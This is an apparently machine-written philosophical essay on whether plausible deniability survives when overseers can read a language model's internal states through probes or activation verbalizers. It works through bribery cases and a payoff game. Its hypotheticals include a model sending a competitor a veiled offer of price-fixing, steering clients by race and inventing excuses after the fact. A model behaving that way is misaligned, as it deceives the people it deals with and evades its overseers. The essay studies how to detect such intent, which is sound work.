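# Plausible deniability when a speaker's internal states can be read

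## Veiled speech and speakers whose internal states can be read

A speaker has plausible deniability when they have got a message across but can still deny having meant it, because nobody can prove the denial false. The stock example is a driver who has run a red light and asks the police officer whether they could perhaps settle the ticket right here. A corrupt officer will understand that he is offering a bribe, but if an honest officer objects, the driver can say he only wanted to pay his fine. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have studied such exchanges for more than half a century, and courts have to interpret them in cases of bribery, extortion and sexual harassment. Nobody could read the driver's mind to check his intent, but researchers have recently learned to read some of the internal states of language models, the AI systems that generate text. This raises the question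 of whether a hint still protects a speaker if someone can check the speaker's intent by reading those states.

*The logic of indirect speech*, by Pinker, Nowak and Lee, argues that a driver facing a ticket can hint at a bribe to keep the chance of avoiding the ticket without risking arrest. He does not know whether the officer is corrupt or honest. If he says nothing, he gets a ticket either way. If he openly offers $50 to avoid the ticket, a corrupt officer takes the money and an honest one arrests him. If he hints, a corrupt officer still takes the money, but an honest one only writes the ticket. The honest officer recognises the offer too, but she does not arrest him because a prosecutor could not prove bribery beyond a reasonable doubt from such vague wording.

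The honest officer's restraint needs explaining, since what is obvious to her might also be obvious to a jury. Pinker (2007), in *The evolutionary social psychology of off-record indirect speech acts*, assumes that some honest drivers make the same remark innocently, and that a failed arrest exposes the officer to a charge of false arrest and her department to damages. The more often innocent drivers make the remark, the less attractive an arrest is to her. In what follows, the corrupt officer is a friendly hearer, who would welcome the hidden message, and the honest officer is a hostile hearer, who would punish it. The driver has to find one wording that serves him with both.

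### Saying, implicating and insinuating

In the narrow sense used here, to say something is to put it into the literal content of one's words. A driver who tells a police officer "I'll pay you $50" has said that he will pay. People can do many things without saying that they are doing them. Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, recall a scene in *Schindler's List* where Schindler empties a bag of diamonds in front of an SS commandant to buy the release of his workers. The commandant remarks that he is not saying he accepts them, only that he is uncomfortable with them on the table, and puts them in his pocket.

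An implicature is something a speaker conveys beyond the literal content of the words, which the hearer infers from context. In an example from H. P. Grice, the philosopher who coined the term in 1975, a motorist tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the reply would be useless if it were shut, so the motorist infers that it is open. The passer-by would readily confirm this if asked.

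An insinuation is an indirect message that the speaker wants the hearer to understand but does not want to be held responsible for. In one of Lee and Pinker's examples, a speaker tells the foreman of the jury in a gangster's trial that jury service is an important civic responsibility, that the foreman has a wife and children, and that the speaker knows he will do the right thing. The remark contains no explicit threat, but the foreman will understand it as one. Unlike the passer-by, who would happily spell out his meaning, this speaker would refuse to do so.

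Indirect speech, the wider category, conveys a message that the hearer must infer because the speaker doesn't state it. Some indirect speech is not deniable. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but Pinker points out that it has become such a conventional request that a speaker at the dinner table could not plausibly claim to have meant anything else. To be deniable, a remark usually has to be one the speaker made up for the occasion.

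All of these cases involve a communicative intention, which is the aim of getting a hearer to believe or do something, at least partly through the hearer's recognising that aim. The driver wants the officer to forget the ticket, and his remark can achieve this only if she sees that he wants it and is prepared to pay. A driver who fakes tears also wants to escape the ticket, but his aim is not communicative, because the tears work best on an officer who does not see through them. Insinuation is odd because the speaker needs the hearer to recognise an intention that he is ready to disown a moment later.

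The hearer cannot observe the speaker's purpose. She has to infer the purpose that best explains his words and tone of voice, given the situation and what she knows about people in general. Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, gives the example of Bassa, a driver whom an officer has caught doing 50 in a 30 zone. Bassa mentions that he has plenty of cash on him and asks whether there is any way to settle this right now. When the officer reminds him that bribery is illegal, he protests that he was just wondering if he could pay the fine on the spot. It is unlikely that he is so naive. But among so many drivers, a few surely believe that speeding fines are paid at the roadside, and the officer knows nothing about Bassa that would rule out his being one of them.

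The hearer can nevertheless be very confident. Peet reports that when Lee and Pinker showed people a similar dialogue, most put the probability that the speaker was offering a bribe at 99%. But what is evident to the hearer may not be verifiable, meaning provable to a third party, who usually has less evidence. Pinker observes that an eavesdropper has little to go on besides the words, knowing neither the history between the two people nor how they carried themselves. A jury is in much the same situation. Better listening would not entirely solve this problem because, according to *Communication and deniability*, there is always some gap between what a sentence encodes and what a speaker communicates with it in context. A denial is therefore always possible in theory, though people find some denials far more credible than others.

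### A speaker that others can inspect

A language model produces its text in small pieces, each the result of a long calculation. Whoever controls the machine can store every intermediate number, and can run the same text through the network again and get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. They can also stop the calculation partway, change some of the numbers, and let it continue to see whether the output changes. No investigator can remove the thought of a bribe from the driver's mind and rerun his roadside conversation to find out whether he would have chosen the same words.

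Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment of this sort on the company's own model, Claude. Researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, they found a pattern associated with the word "soccer" in the model's internal activity. When they replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby" and left everything else alone, Claude's answer changed to rugby. Finding the first pattern showed only a correlation, but the swap showed that the pattern helped produce the answer, a kind of evidence a police officer never has.

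Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The network works through the text in successive stages, called layers, and each layer produces its own activations for every word or fragment of a word. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activations go with a particular property, such as lying. An activation verbalizer is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It can answer open questions, while a probe only gives a score on one property, but its description is generated text and may be wrong.

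Chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while it works towards an answer. Anyone with access can read it as ordinary prose, but *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that this reasoning is not always what caused the answer. A detector's false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, so a detector with a 1% rate will flag about 100 of every 10,000 innocent messages it checks.

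Inspection is the examination of a speaker's internal states by any such method, and a reading is its result. The overseer is the person or body responsible for checking an AI system's conduct. Somebody who only exchanges messages with a model through a website is in the police officer's position and has to infer everything from the words and the circumstances, but the overseer can also have access to the model's internal states.

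Suppose a company uses a language model to negotiate prices, and the model writes to a competitor that everybody would be better off if this price war ended. A competitor open to collusion may take the remark as an invitation, but a regulator who finds it has little evidence of one. If the company has kept records of the model's internal states, it can check those from when the model composed the sentence for signs of a plan to fix prices. It is enough here that some internal state steers the model's choice of words towards leading the hearer to a certain conclusion, and that an overseer can identify this state. Whether a model has intentions in the full sense that people do is a separate dispute.

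### The argument against deniability

If an overseer can do that, indirect speech seems to lose its point for a model. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Indirect speech sacrifices clarity for protection.
2. The protection comes from intent that nobody can verify.
3. Inspection verifies intent.
4. So an inspected speaker gains nothing by being indirect.

The first premise is the least contentious. Pinker and colleagues call indirect speech inefficient and easily misunderstood. In an episode of *Seinfeld* that Pinker retells, George Costanza turns down his date's invitation to come up for coffee and realises too late that she did not mean coffee. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* describes a "loophole" theory of the benefit to speakers, on which a vague speaker can take a meaning back when someone openly challenges it, protecting both his reputation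 and the relationship.

Speakers also have reasons other than deniability for being indirect, such as politeness. Hinting at a request lets the hearer ignore it without publicly refusing, and this courtesy may survive even if everybody knows what the speaker wanted. The conclusion is therefore too strong. The argument supports at most the weaker claim that an inspected speaker gains no protection from indirectness, and that is the claim worth testing.

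Premises 2 and 3 are the disputed ones. Peet's account fits the second, since it attributes Bassa's protection to what the officer does not know, and a reading of Bassa's internal states might supply that knowledge. Berstler, in *Non-Epistemic Deniability*, argues that ignorance is only part of the explanation, because social norms sometimes forbid people to act on things they all know. Where such a norm protects the speaker, proof of intent would change little. Camp argues in *Just saying, just kidding* that a speaker's liability, in ordinary conversation and in law, depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to interpret the words in context, not on the intentions the actual speaker claims to have had. On this view, a speaker whose words allow only one reasonable interpretation is liable without any inspection of their internal states, while one whose words allow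 several might keep some protection even after an unfavourable reading.

The third premise depends on the tools and on what exactly they detect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. For example, suppose someone could read the driver's thoughts and found the word "bribe" there. A man offering a bribe would have that word in mind, but so would an innocent man worried that his question about the fine might sound like an offer.

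Models present a similar difficulty. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude not to think about something, the concept showed up less strongly than when they told it to think about it, but much more strongly than when they never mentioned it. The company also calls its method imperfect, partly because it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, roughly a word or part of one. "Bribe" might be a single token, but it takes more than one word to express the intention that a hearer grasp an offer, and do so by recognising that the speaker wants this. An overseer would need evidence of that whole intention before calling the driver's denial false.

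## What deniability is, and what a reading would change

Suppose for now that the overseer has a reading that correctly shows whether a model, when it composed a remark, intended to make an offer and to have the hearer recognise it. Whether the model could still deny the offer depends on what deniability is. Berstler notes that philosophers, linguists and social scientists generally take it to be epistemic, meaning that it depends on what the hearer believes or knows, or on what her evidence entitles her to do. A reading adds to the hearer's evidence, so it should weaken this kind of deniability, though how much varies between accounts.

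### Believable denials

Berstler rejects the simple account of deniability that the phrase "plausible deniability" suggests. On that account, which Berstler traces to an earlier paper by Peet, a speaker has deniability for an act, relative to a particular hearer, if and only if that hearer would find her denial of the act plausible. Berstler rejects it because of a case adapted from Camp, in which Barbara, a white estate agent, is showing houses in a wealthy suburb to a Black couple, Dan and Jasmine. She suggests that they might be more comfortable in Ashwood, a historically Black town nearby, which she hesitates before calling "transitional". Dan asks whether she is suggesting this because they are Black. Barbara says goodness no, that has nothing to do with it.

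Dan finds this denial outrageous. On the simple account Barbara therefore has no deniability, yet she is better protected than if she had told the couple outright that Black people did not belong in the suburb. Berstler describes how frustrated hearers like Dan wish the speaker had said aloud what she insinuated, because then they could have caught her. Pinker concedes that most of the stock examples of veiled bribes and threats are also so transparent that nobody would believe the denial.

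Dan does much more than suspect the speaker's intention, so it also doesn't help to say that the hearer merely suspects it. Witek (2024), in *Gricean insinuation and the fake one-way mirror effect*, quotes the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who wrote in 1964 that an insinuating speaker wants the audience "to suspect, but not more than suspect" the intention. Witek points out that a hearer who merely suspects an intention has not recognised it, so on Strawson's view insinuation would not be communication.

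If a language model did Barbara's job and Dan had an accurate reading showing that it meant the insult, he could take the reading to the agency or to a regulator. The simple account, on which deniability is a matter of believable denials, cannot explain what he has gained. On that account, the reading would change nothing for Dan, since he already disbelieved the denial. For other hearers, the effect would depend on whether they trusted the reading. Someone who thought the tool was a gimmick might still find the denial plausible, and the model would keep its deniability however good the tool was.

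An overseer also has to be careful about which denial she is testing. Barbara denies a motive when she says that race had nothing to do with her suggestion. A model in her place might steer the couple towards Ashwood because of their race while hoping that they would not notice, which would be discrimination without insinuation. If a reading showed that race had influenced the recommendation, it would prove the denial false, but it would not show that the model had wanted to convey anything about race to the couple.

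### What the hearer does not know

The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou define deniability by what the hearer knows, in a 2023 article that Berstler both criticises and builds on. On their initial definition, a speaker has deniability for an act, relative to a hearer, if and only if the hearer would not know whether she performed the act if she denied it. People can find a claim wildly implausible and still not know that it is false, so Barbara can have deniability even though Dan thinks her denial is absurd.

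Dinges and Zakkou explain why Barbara should care whether Dan knows what she insinuated or is only nearly sure. They rely on the knowledge norm, a principle from the philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley. Under this norm, it is epistemically permissible (acceptable by the standards for good evidence, as opposed to those of law or good manners) to treat a proposition as a reason for action if and only if one knows it. So if Dan does not know what Barbara insinuated, he may not accuse her of lying or lodge a discrimination complaint because of it. According to Dinges and Zakkou, he may not even resent her privately. This is hard to accept, since a person with Dan's evidence seems entitled to some resentment. It suggests that the norm is too strict for some reactions, even if not for formal complaints.

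The definition makes deniability relative to a hearer, so a speaker can gain or lose it as the hearer's evidence changes. Berstler gives the example of Lorna, a politician who drunkenly tells a constituent, Ben, that she supports a bill only because she has taken money from the oil industry. Lorna gains deniability when a concussion makes Ben forget the conversation, and loses it when treatment restores his memory. A reading of stored activations could have the same effect as Ben's recovery. A model might have deniability when it sends a competitor an offer of collusion, then lose it a month later when the company examines the stored activations. The competitor cannot examine them, so the model keeps its deniability relative to him until somebody tells him the result.

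Because the definition depends on what the hearer knows after a denial, the denial itself can weaken deniability. Dinges and Zakkou observe that a bad liar may give herself away when she denies something, and so lose her deniability. This risk is greater for a model than for Barbara, because an overseer can inspect the computation that produced the denial as well as the one that produced the hint.

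On this definition, an accurate reading would end deniability if the overseer could know from it what the model meant. Without evidence that the tool is reliable, a correct reading is no more use to her than a lucky guess. She needs to have seen the tool tested or have good reason to trust the people who tested it.

Dinges and Zakkou do not insist on the knowledge norm, and their final definition leaves it out. A speaker has deniability for an act, relative to a hearer and an action the hearer might take, if and only if, were the speaker to deny the act, the standards for good evidence would forbid the hearer to treat the act as a reason for taking that action. So a speaker may have deniability relative to one response but not another. The honest officer's grounds for thinking a driver has offered a bribe may be good enough for her to ask him what he means, yet too weak for her to arrest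 him.

Under this version of the definition, a reading can reduce deniability gradually. A moderately reliable reading might justify a company in suspending a model from price negotiations while someone reviews its records, but not in telling a regulator that the model had tried to fix prices. As the tool improves, the speaker can escape fewer responses. The definition does not specify how much evidence each response requires, so an overseer would have to decide this separately for each response she considered.

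No improvement in the tool would remove other kinds of protection. Dinges and Zakkou distinguish deniability from what they call untouchability, which a speaker has when the hearer would be foolish to react, for instance because the speaker controls the hearer's funding. Berstler adds the protection that comes from social norms. In *(Not Necessarily Credible) Deniability*, Soria Ruiz, Cepollaro and López de Sa argue against all epistemic theories, on which a speaker has deniability only if the wording preserves uncertainty about what she meant. They sketch a view based on norms instead.

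### Near certainty without knowledge

In his 2024 paper, Peet offers a rival epistemic account. He argues that a speaker can make her intended message obvious and still keep deniability, because she can give the hearer a high justified credence (a degree of confidence that fits the evidence) that she intended it without putting the hearer in a position to know it. Dinges and Zakkou's definitions concern what the hearer may do once the speaker has denied the act, but on Peet's account the hearer lacks knowledge from the moment of hearing the remark, whether or not a denial follows.

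His model is a lottery. Somebody who holds one ticket out of a million should be almost certain that it will lose. Still, most people would hesitate to say that she knows it will, and it would be odd for her to tear it up before the draw. Philosophers disagree about why, but one common explanation is that her only evidence is the number of tickets, which would be the same if she held the winning one.

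The police officer who stops Bassa, the speeding driver with plenty of cash on him, is in much the same position. If Bassa were one of the few drivers who ask such a question sincerely, she would have heard the same words. She can therefore be almost certain what he means and still not know what he means. This explains how a blatant hint can be deniable, which the account based on believable denials could not explain.

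The comparison is imperfect because the holder of a ticket in a fair lottery cannot find out anything that sets hers apart from the others, while drivers differ in manner and circumstances. An experienced officer may notice that Bassa glances at her colleague before he mentions the cash. If an innocent driver would not have done that, she may know what he meant. Peet's account therefore fits best when the hearer has little to go on besides the words, which is generally true of a person reading a message from a model.

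An accurate reading would remove this protection. The officer can't tell an innocent Bassa from a guilty one by anything she observes, but the two differ in what they are trying to do, and she could learn which one she faced from a reading that tracked this difference. She would be like a ticket holder who has checked her number against the draw. On Peet's account, greater confidence alone would not help her, just as a ticket holder still would not know she had lost if the lottery sold two million tickets instead of one million.

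### Rebuilding the context

Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, uses relevance theory to explain why some denials convince people and others only annoy them. Relevance theory is an account of communication by the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson. On this theory, the hearer constructs the context of a remark while interpreting it. He adds assumptions, starting with those that come to mind most easily, until the remark tells him enough to justify the effort of processing it. Suppose A asks B to come to the cinema and B answers that it's a sunny day. A adds the assumption that people like to be outdoors in fine weather and concludes that B does not want to come.

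According to Mazzarella, a full denial withdraws one interpretation and supplies another, as in "I didn't mean to suggest this, I only meant that." The speaker invites the hearer to reconstruct the context from different assumptions. Sometimes she adds assumptions. A fundraiser who has told a wealthy man that the campaign is counting on him to show leadership can explain, when he says he cannot give money, that volunteering or recruiting supporters would also be leadership. Sometimes she removes an assumption, as when a person who has invited a date up to see some etchings protests that the invitation had no hidden meaning and that they had talked about etchings at dinner. Sometimes she replaces one set of assumptions with another, as when the driver tells the officer that he was only wondering whether he could pay the fine on a mobile terminal.

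A hearer is more likely to accept the new context if the remark would have been worth making in it. In another of Grice's examples, a referee writes to a committee that is hiring a philosopher and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. The committee concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. If the referee denied suggesting this, his denial would leave the reference without a purpose. If he had said the same thing to a committee member in casual conversation, he could more credibly claim to have misjudged what she wanted to know.

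The assumptions in the new context must also be ones the speaker could have expected the hearer to think of with about as much effort as the original interpretation took. In Mazzarella's version of the estate agent case, the couple are childless, and the agent claims to have meant that they would find few people to socialise with among so many young families. She could also have claimed to be thinking of the shortage of boutiques, but that would be harder to believe if the couple had the neighbourhood's residents in mind and not its shops. What the speaker knows about the hearer matters too. Someone who says Steve is meeting a woman tonight can deny having meant a date if she is talking to a flatmate who barely knows Steve, but she can hardly deny it to Gina, who is known to be in love with him.

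A denial that passes these tests shows only that a speaker could have had the innocent context in mind. Mazzarella describes the new context as the one the speaker "pretends to have had in mind" when she spoke. A reading would reveal the context she actually had in mind. With a language model, the overseer could also tell when the excuse was invented, because the activations recorded while the model composed its remark are separate from those recorded while it composed its excuse. Suppose the earlier activations represent the ticket, a payment to the officer and the chance that she will accept, and a mobile terminal appears only after the officer objects. Then the model made up the terminal in reply to the objection. A human driver can also invent his explanation after the objection, but he leaves no record of when he did it.

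Finding the incriminating context is much stronger evidence than failing to find the innocent one. Speakers take most of their assumptions for granted, and a driver who has always paid his fines by card may ask how to settle one without thinking about card terminals. The tool might also have missed an assumption that was there.

An accurate reading would also support some denials. Mazzarella distinguishes strong implicatures, which the speaker had in mind and the hearer must derive to make sense of the remark, from weak ones. A weak implicature is typically one of a range of conclusions the hearer might draw, any of which would make sense of the remark, and the speaker need not have thought of that one in particular. She cites an experiment by Sternau and colleagues (2017) in which people considered weak implicatures easier to deny. Suppose a model in charge of pricing writes to a competitor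 that it has been a hard year for everybody, and the competitor takes this as a proposal to end the price war. If the model wanted only to create some fellow feeling and had no particular conclusion in mind, a reading would find no proposal. The model could truthfully deny having made one, even if it stood to gain from the competitor's interpretation.

### Whether a detector's score can give knowledge

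So far the overseer has had a reading that simply tells her the truth. A probe gives her a number. Say that a model has made Bassa's remark on behalf of a driver, and that a probe trained to recognise veiled offers gives it a score of 0.95. Suppose too that the score is calibrated, so that 95% of the remarks that receive it really are offers. (A raw score need not have this property, and the error rates that researchers have measured are a separate matter.) If Peet is right about lotteries, the score may leave the model's deniability intact:

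1. A speaker keeps epistemic deniability as long as the hearer does not know that the speaker meant the message.
2. Purely statistical evidence never gives knowledge, however probable it makes the conclusion.
3. A detector's score is purely statistical evidence.
4. So a score of 0.95 does not remove deniability.

By the same reasoning, a probability of 0.999 would not remove deniability either. Lee and Pinker's participants reached 99% from the dialogue alone, which is already higher than 0.95. If a high probability were enough to remove deniability, the speaker in that dialogue would have had none even without a reading.

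The overseer can combine the score with what she already believes. If the 99% is accurate, then of 100,000 such remarks, 99,000 are offers and 1,000 are innocent. A detector that flags 95% of the offers and 5% of the innocent remarks will flag 94,050 offers and 50 innocent remarks, so the probability that a flagged remark is an offer rises to about 99.95%. This calculation holds only if whatever made the innocent remarks sound like offers does not also mislead the detector. If the detector is reacting to suspicious wording, it will flag nearly all of the 1,000 innocent remarks, and the overseer will learn almost nothing. Even when the calculation holds, 99.95% is lower than the probability that a given ticket in a big lottery will lose, so by the argument above she still does not know that the remark was an offer.

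One could reject the first premise, as Dinges and Zakkou's final definition does by letting the necessary evidence vary with the response. One could also accept the knowledge norm and still give the overseer a reason to act. An overseer who does not know that the model offered a bribe may know that it probably did, and that probability can be her reason. It is a good reason to take precautions, such as having a person approve the model's messages, but a poor reason to accuse the model, because an accusation asserts that it did make the offer. On this view, a score could justify supervising the model without refuting its denial.

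A more direct objection to the third premise is that a reading is causally connected to the state it reports. The size of a lottery does not affect which ticket wins, whereas a newspaper prints the winning number because of the draw. People who learn from the newspaper that they lost know it, even if the paper misprints results more often than any given ticket wins. People also learn from thermometers and blood tests, which are fallible. If the model's intention to make an offer helped produce the activations from which the probe computed its score, the score seems more like the newspaper's report than the size of the lottery.

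As stated, this objection proves too much. Bassa's words are also causally connected to his intention, since he chose them to make the offer. If any causal connection were enough, the officer would already have known his intention. She didn't, because the innocent driver would have said the same thing. For a reading to give her that knowledge, it has to differ between the two cases. A probe that responds to the idea of bribery fails this test, as the words do, because an innocent speaker may also have bribery in mind. Its score is causally connected to something inside the model, but it would have been just as high without the intention to offer a bribe.

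Researchers can test for the right connection with an experiment like the one in which Anthropic replaced "soccer" with "rugby". They could suppress the state they take to be the intention, leave the topic of bribery in place, and see whether the detector's score falls. They would also want to check that the model's wording changes, since a state that didn't influence the words can hardly be the intention behind them. If the detector passes, the third premise is false for that detector, and the argument from lotteries does not apply.

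Even so, a score of 0.95 is probably not enough for knowledge. One remark in twenty with that score is innocent, and hardly anyone would claim to know a lottery result from a newspaper that got one result in twenty wrong. Better tools can reduce this unreliability, whereas the argument from lotteries would apply to a detector of any quality. The overseer can also investigate the errors, which a ticket holder cannot do before the draw. Suppose she finds that the false alarms all come from conversations in which somebody had already mentioned corruption. If nobody mentioned it in this one, she has grounds for discounting those errors. She can't learn this from an average error rate, so a detector whose mistakes she understands may give her knowledge when another with a better average does not.

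If the overseer does come to know what the model meant, the model loses its epistemic deniability relative to her, on Peet's account and on both of Dinges and Zakkou's definitions. Other people can learn it from her, but they will not have seen the tests, and a court or a regulator may not take her word for it. What she knows would then still not be verifiable, and the model could go on denying it to that court or regulator.

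## Why indirectness pays only while intent is hard to prove

The value of deniability to a speaker depends on what the hearer could do to him without it. A driver who risks prison has far more reason to choose his words carefully than one who risks a scolding. Pinker and colleagues modeled this as a simple mathematical game, which Lee and Pinker later developed and tested on people. Neither paper considers a speaker whose internal states can be read, but adding one probability to the game would cover that case.

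### The driver's three options

The driver in the game wants the lowest expected cost, meaning his average cost if he faced the same situation many times. A bribe costs him B, a ticket T and an arrest for bribery A. The bribe has to cost less than the ticket, or he would never want to pay it, and the arrest has to cost more than the ticket, or he would lose nothing by trying. A share q of the officers are honest, and he cannot tell whether his officer is one of them.

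A driver who stays silent pays T for the ticket. If he openly offers a bribe, he pays B when the officer is corrupt and A for the arrest when she is honest. If a share q of officers are honest, his expected cost is (1−q)B + qA, which equals T when q is (T−B)/(A−B). With a $50 bribe, a $100 ticket and a $1,000 arrest, that share is about 5%, so an open offer is cheaper than silence only where fewer than about 5% of officers are honest.

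With a veiled offer, the driver also has to consider whether the officer will act on it. Let p_d be the chance that a corrupt (dishonest) officer takes it up, and p_h the chance that an honest officer arrests him for it. An officer who does not act on the remark writes the ticket. The expected cost is then:

(1−q)[p_d·B + (1−p_d)T] + q[p_h·A + (1−p_h)T]

Suppose p_d is 0.9 and p_h is 0.02. With a veiled offer, the driver pays $55 on average when the officer is corrupt and $118 when she is honest. If half the officers are honest, his average is $86.50, compared with $100 for silence and $525 for the open offer. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the figures only illustrate the calculation.

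The veiled offer beats both silence and an open offer because corrupt officers act on it far more often than honest ones do. Compared with silence, an open offer brings an expected gain of (1−q)(T−B) from corrupt officers and an expected loss of q(A−T) from honest ones. A veiled offer multiplies the gain by p_d and the loss by p_h. If the two probabilities were equal, it would shrink both by the same factor, so a driver who stood to profit from an open offer would do better to make one, and a driver who stood to lose by it would do better to say nothing. This is why Lee and Pinker find that indirect speech is never the best choice when both kinds of officer respond to it alike. If p_h is lower than p_d, however, the veiled offer always has the lowest expected cost for some range of q. With the figures above, this range runs from about 0.6% to 71% honest officers.

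In both papers, the probabilities depend on how direct the remark is. Lee and Pinker imagine a corrupt officer who acts once he is 80% certain that the driver is offering a bribe, and an honest one who acts only at 99%. The driver should then choose a remark that leaves the officer between 80% and 99% certain. Pinker and colleagues get the same result even when an officer's readiness to act rises smoothly with directness instead of jumping at a threshold, as long as corrupt officers are clearly readier than honest ones over some range. A driver who does not know the thresholds can become more direct step by step. He might start by remarking on the beautiful morning, then say how much he admires the police, and suggest settling the matter without paperwork only if the officer seems receptive.

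### Whether people reason like the driver

People hint more when they are unsure whether the hearer will welcome a proposal than when a request is merely awkward, which suggests that indirectness is not simply extreme politeness. Lee and Pinker had 114 people read scenarios and choose which of five phrasings was closest to what the speaker would say. In one scenario, a new employee at a finance firm needed help with a statistical analysis. The researchers varied how senior the hearer was, how well the two knew each other and how much time the favour would take. Even when all of these made the request more awkward, participants mostly expected a polite but direct request, and at most 34% chose a hint. When the speaker did not know whether the hearer would welcome the proposal, 58% chose a hint for a bribe, 86% for a threat and 91% for a sexual advance.

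A second experiment tested the game more closely. Participants imagined driving through a fictional former Soviet republic where the police falsely accused them of speeding. For each of eight stops, they learned what share of the local officers were honest and what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest would cost. They then divided 100 points among four remarks, ranging from saying they had learned their lesson to openly offering a fifty. As the game predicts, they preferred more direct remarks when the ticket was relatively expensive and less direct ones when more officers were honest. For each of the three indirect remarks, they also thought an honest officer was less likely to make an arrest than a corrupt officer was to accept the bribe. The game requires this difference between p_h and p_d.

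The experiment had usable answers from only 23 Harvard students, with no money at stake, so it supports the direction of the effects but not their size. When participants knew that every officer was corrupt, the game made an open offer the best choice, yet many of them were still rather vague. Lee and Pinker suggest that an open offer carries an emotional burden that the payoffs leave out, partly because it makes the request common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Reading the driver's internal states to prove intent to a court would not necessarily remove this reason for hinting.

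### Evident to the officer, provable in court

Both officers can tell what the driver intends, but neither can prove it. This does not stop the corrupt officer from taking the money, because he never has to justify himself to a court. Only the officer who wants to punish the driver has to convince someone else.

One finding counts against the idea that the driver is safe because outsiders are less certain of his meaning than the officer is. In another of their experiments, Lee and Pinker asked 31 students to judge how certain various people would be of the meaning of a man's veiled sexual advance. The students thought that a friend who only heard about the remark later would be more certain than the woman he had made it to. The bribe and threat scenarios showed similar trends. Lee and Pinker call the result an anomaly and leave open which of several possible explanations is right.

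The same students thought that the more direct a driver's remark was, the more likely a jury would be to convict him. So they expected outsiders to see through a hint, but still thought it would protect him in court. A friend can gossip on a strong suspicion, while a jury has to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt. Whether intent is verifiable therefore depends on how obvious it is, what evidence the officer can present, and the standard of proof.

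A reading of the driver's internal states could convince the officer, the court or both. Convincing the officer alone would change little, because she is nearly certain already. If no court accepted such readings, the chance of an arrest would stay at about 2% however accurate they were, and the veiled offer would remain as attractive as before. The readings matter mainly because they give the honest officer evidence she can show to others.

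### Adding inspection to the game

Let r be the chance that an honest officer who would otherwise have let the remark pass can use a reading to prove that the driver intended an offer. Her chance of arresting him then rises from p_h to p_h + (1−p_h)r. The value of r depends on the detector's accuracy, how often she uses it, and whether a court accepts the result. If she uses it on one driver in twenty and can prove 60% of the veiled offers it examines, r is 3%.

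Without inspection, the driver saves the following amount by making a veiled offer instead of an open one:

q(1−p_h)(A−T) − (1−q)(1−p_d)(T−B)

The first term is what he saves by veiling the offer, because honest officers mostly don't arrest him for it. The second is what he loses because some corrupt officers don't take the hint. Inspection multiplies the first term by (1−r) and leaves the second unchanged, so only the loss remains when r is 1. If honest officers could always prove his intent, a veiled offer would carry the same risk of arrest as an open one, and it would be the worse choice unless every corrupt officer understood it and acted on it.

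For most drivers, though, the alternative to a veiled offer is silence, because silence is cheaper than an open offer wherever more than 5% of officers are honest. Inspection only has to make the veiled offer more expensive than silence, which can take very little. If half the officers are honest, the veiled offer gains the driver $22.50 on average from corrupt officers. An arrest costs him $900 more than a ticket, so each percentage point added to an honest officer's chance of arresting him costs him $4.50 on average. The veiled offer therefore stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches 5%. It is already 2%, so an r of about 3% is enough.

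If only a tenth of the officers are honest, the gain is $40.50 and each percentage point in the chance of arrest costs only $0.90. The driver can then accept a chance of arrest of up to 45%, and he prefers silence only once r reaches about 44%. The table gives the expected costs without inspection for four shares of honest officers, the value of r at which the veiled offer stops being the cheapest option, and the option that replaces it.

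| Honest officers | Silence | Open offer | Veiled offer | r at which the veiled offer stops being cheapest | Cheapest option beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $69 | $56.26 | 72% | Open offer |
| 5% | $100 | $97.50 | $58.15 | 89% | Open offer |
| 10% | $100 | $145 | $61.30 | 44% | Silence |
| 50% | $100 | $525 | $86.50 | 3% | Silence |

Veiled offers remain the cheapest option at the highest levels of inspection when about 5% of officers are honest, because silence and an open offer then both cost the driver about $100. But once p_h + (1−p_h)r reaches p_d, an honest officer is as likely to act on the remark as a corrupt one, and a veiled offer is no longer the cheapest option for any share of honest officers. With these figures, this happens when r is about 90%.

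The 3% figure also depends on how severe the penalty is. In half of the stops in their second experiment, Lee and Pinker set the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest in the ratio 1 : 9 : 10, so an arrest was hardly worse than a ticket. With those costs, half the officers honest and the same p_d and p_h, the veiled offer is the driver's best choice until r reaches about 18%. The driver then switches to an open offer, because silence means paying for an expensive ticket. Where the penalty for bribery is light, inspection will therefore discourage hints without discouraging bribery.

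### What the driver does next

So a driver who gives up on hinting may fall silent or may speak plainly, depending on the share of honest officers and on the penalties. It might seem that he could also respond to inspection by becoming vaguer. If the reading detects his intention whatever words he uses, the opposite is true. The expected cost of a veiled offer under inspection can be rearranged as:

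T − (1−q)p_d(T−B) + q(A−T)[r + (1−r)p_h]

Once the driver says anything intended as an offer, he faces the part of the cost that contains r alone. Wording affects only p_d and p_h, and inspection multiplies the weight of p_h by (1−r). Vagueness therefore protects him less, but it still makes a corrupt officer more likely to miss the point. Suppose a tenth of officers are honest and the driver can also choose a blunter remark, which 99% of corrupt officers would accept and for which 7% of honest ones would arrest him. Without inspection, the original remark is slightly cheaper, at $61.30 against $61.75. When r is 40%, the blunter one is cheaper, at $95.23 against $96.58.

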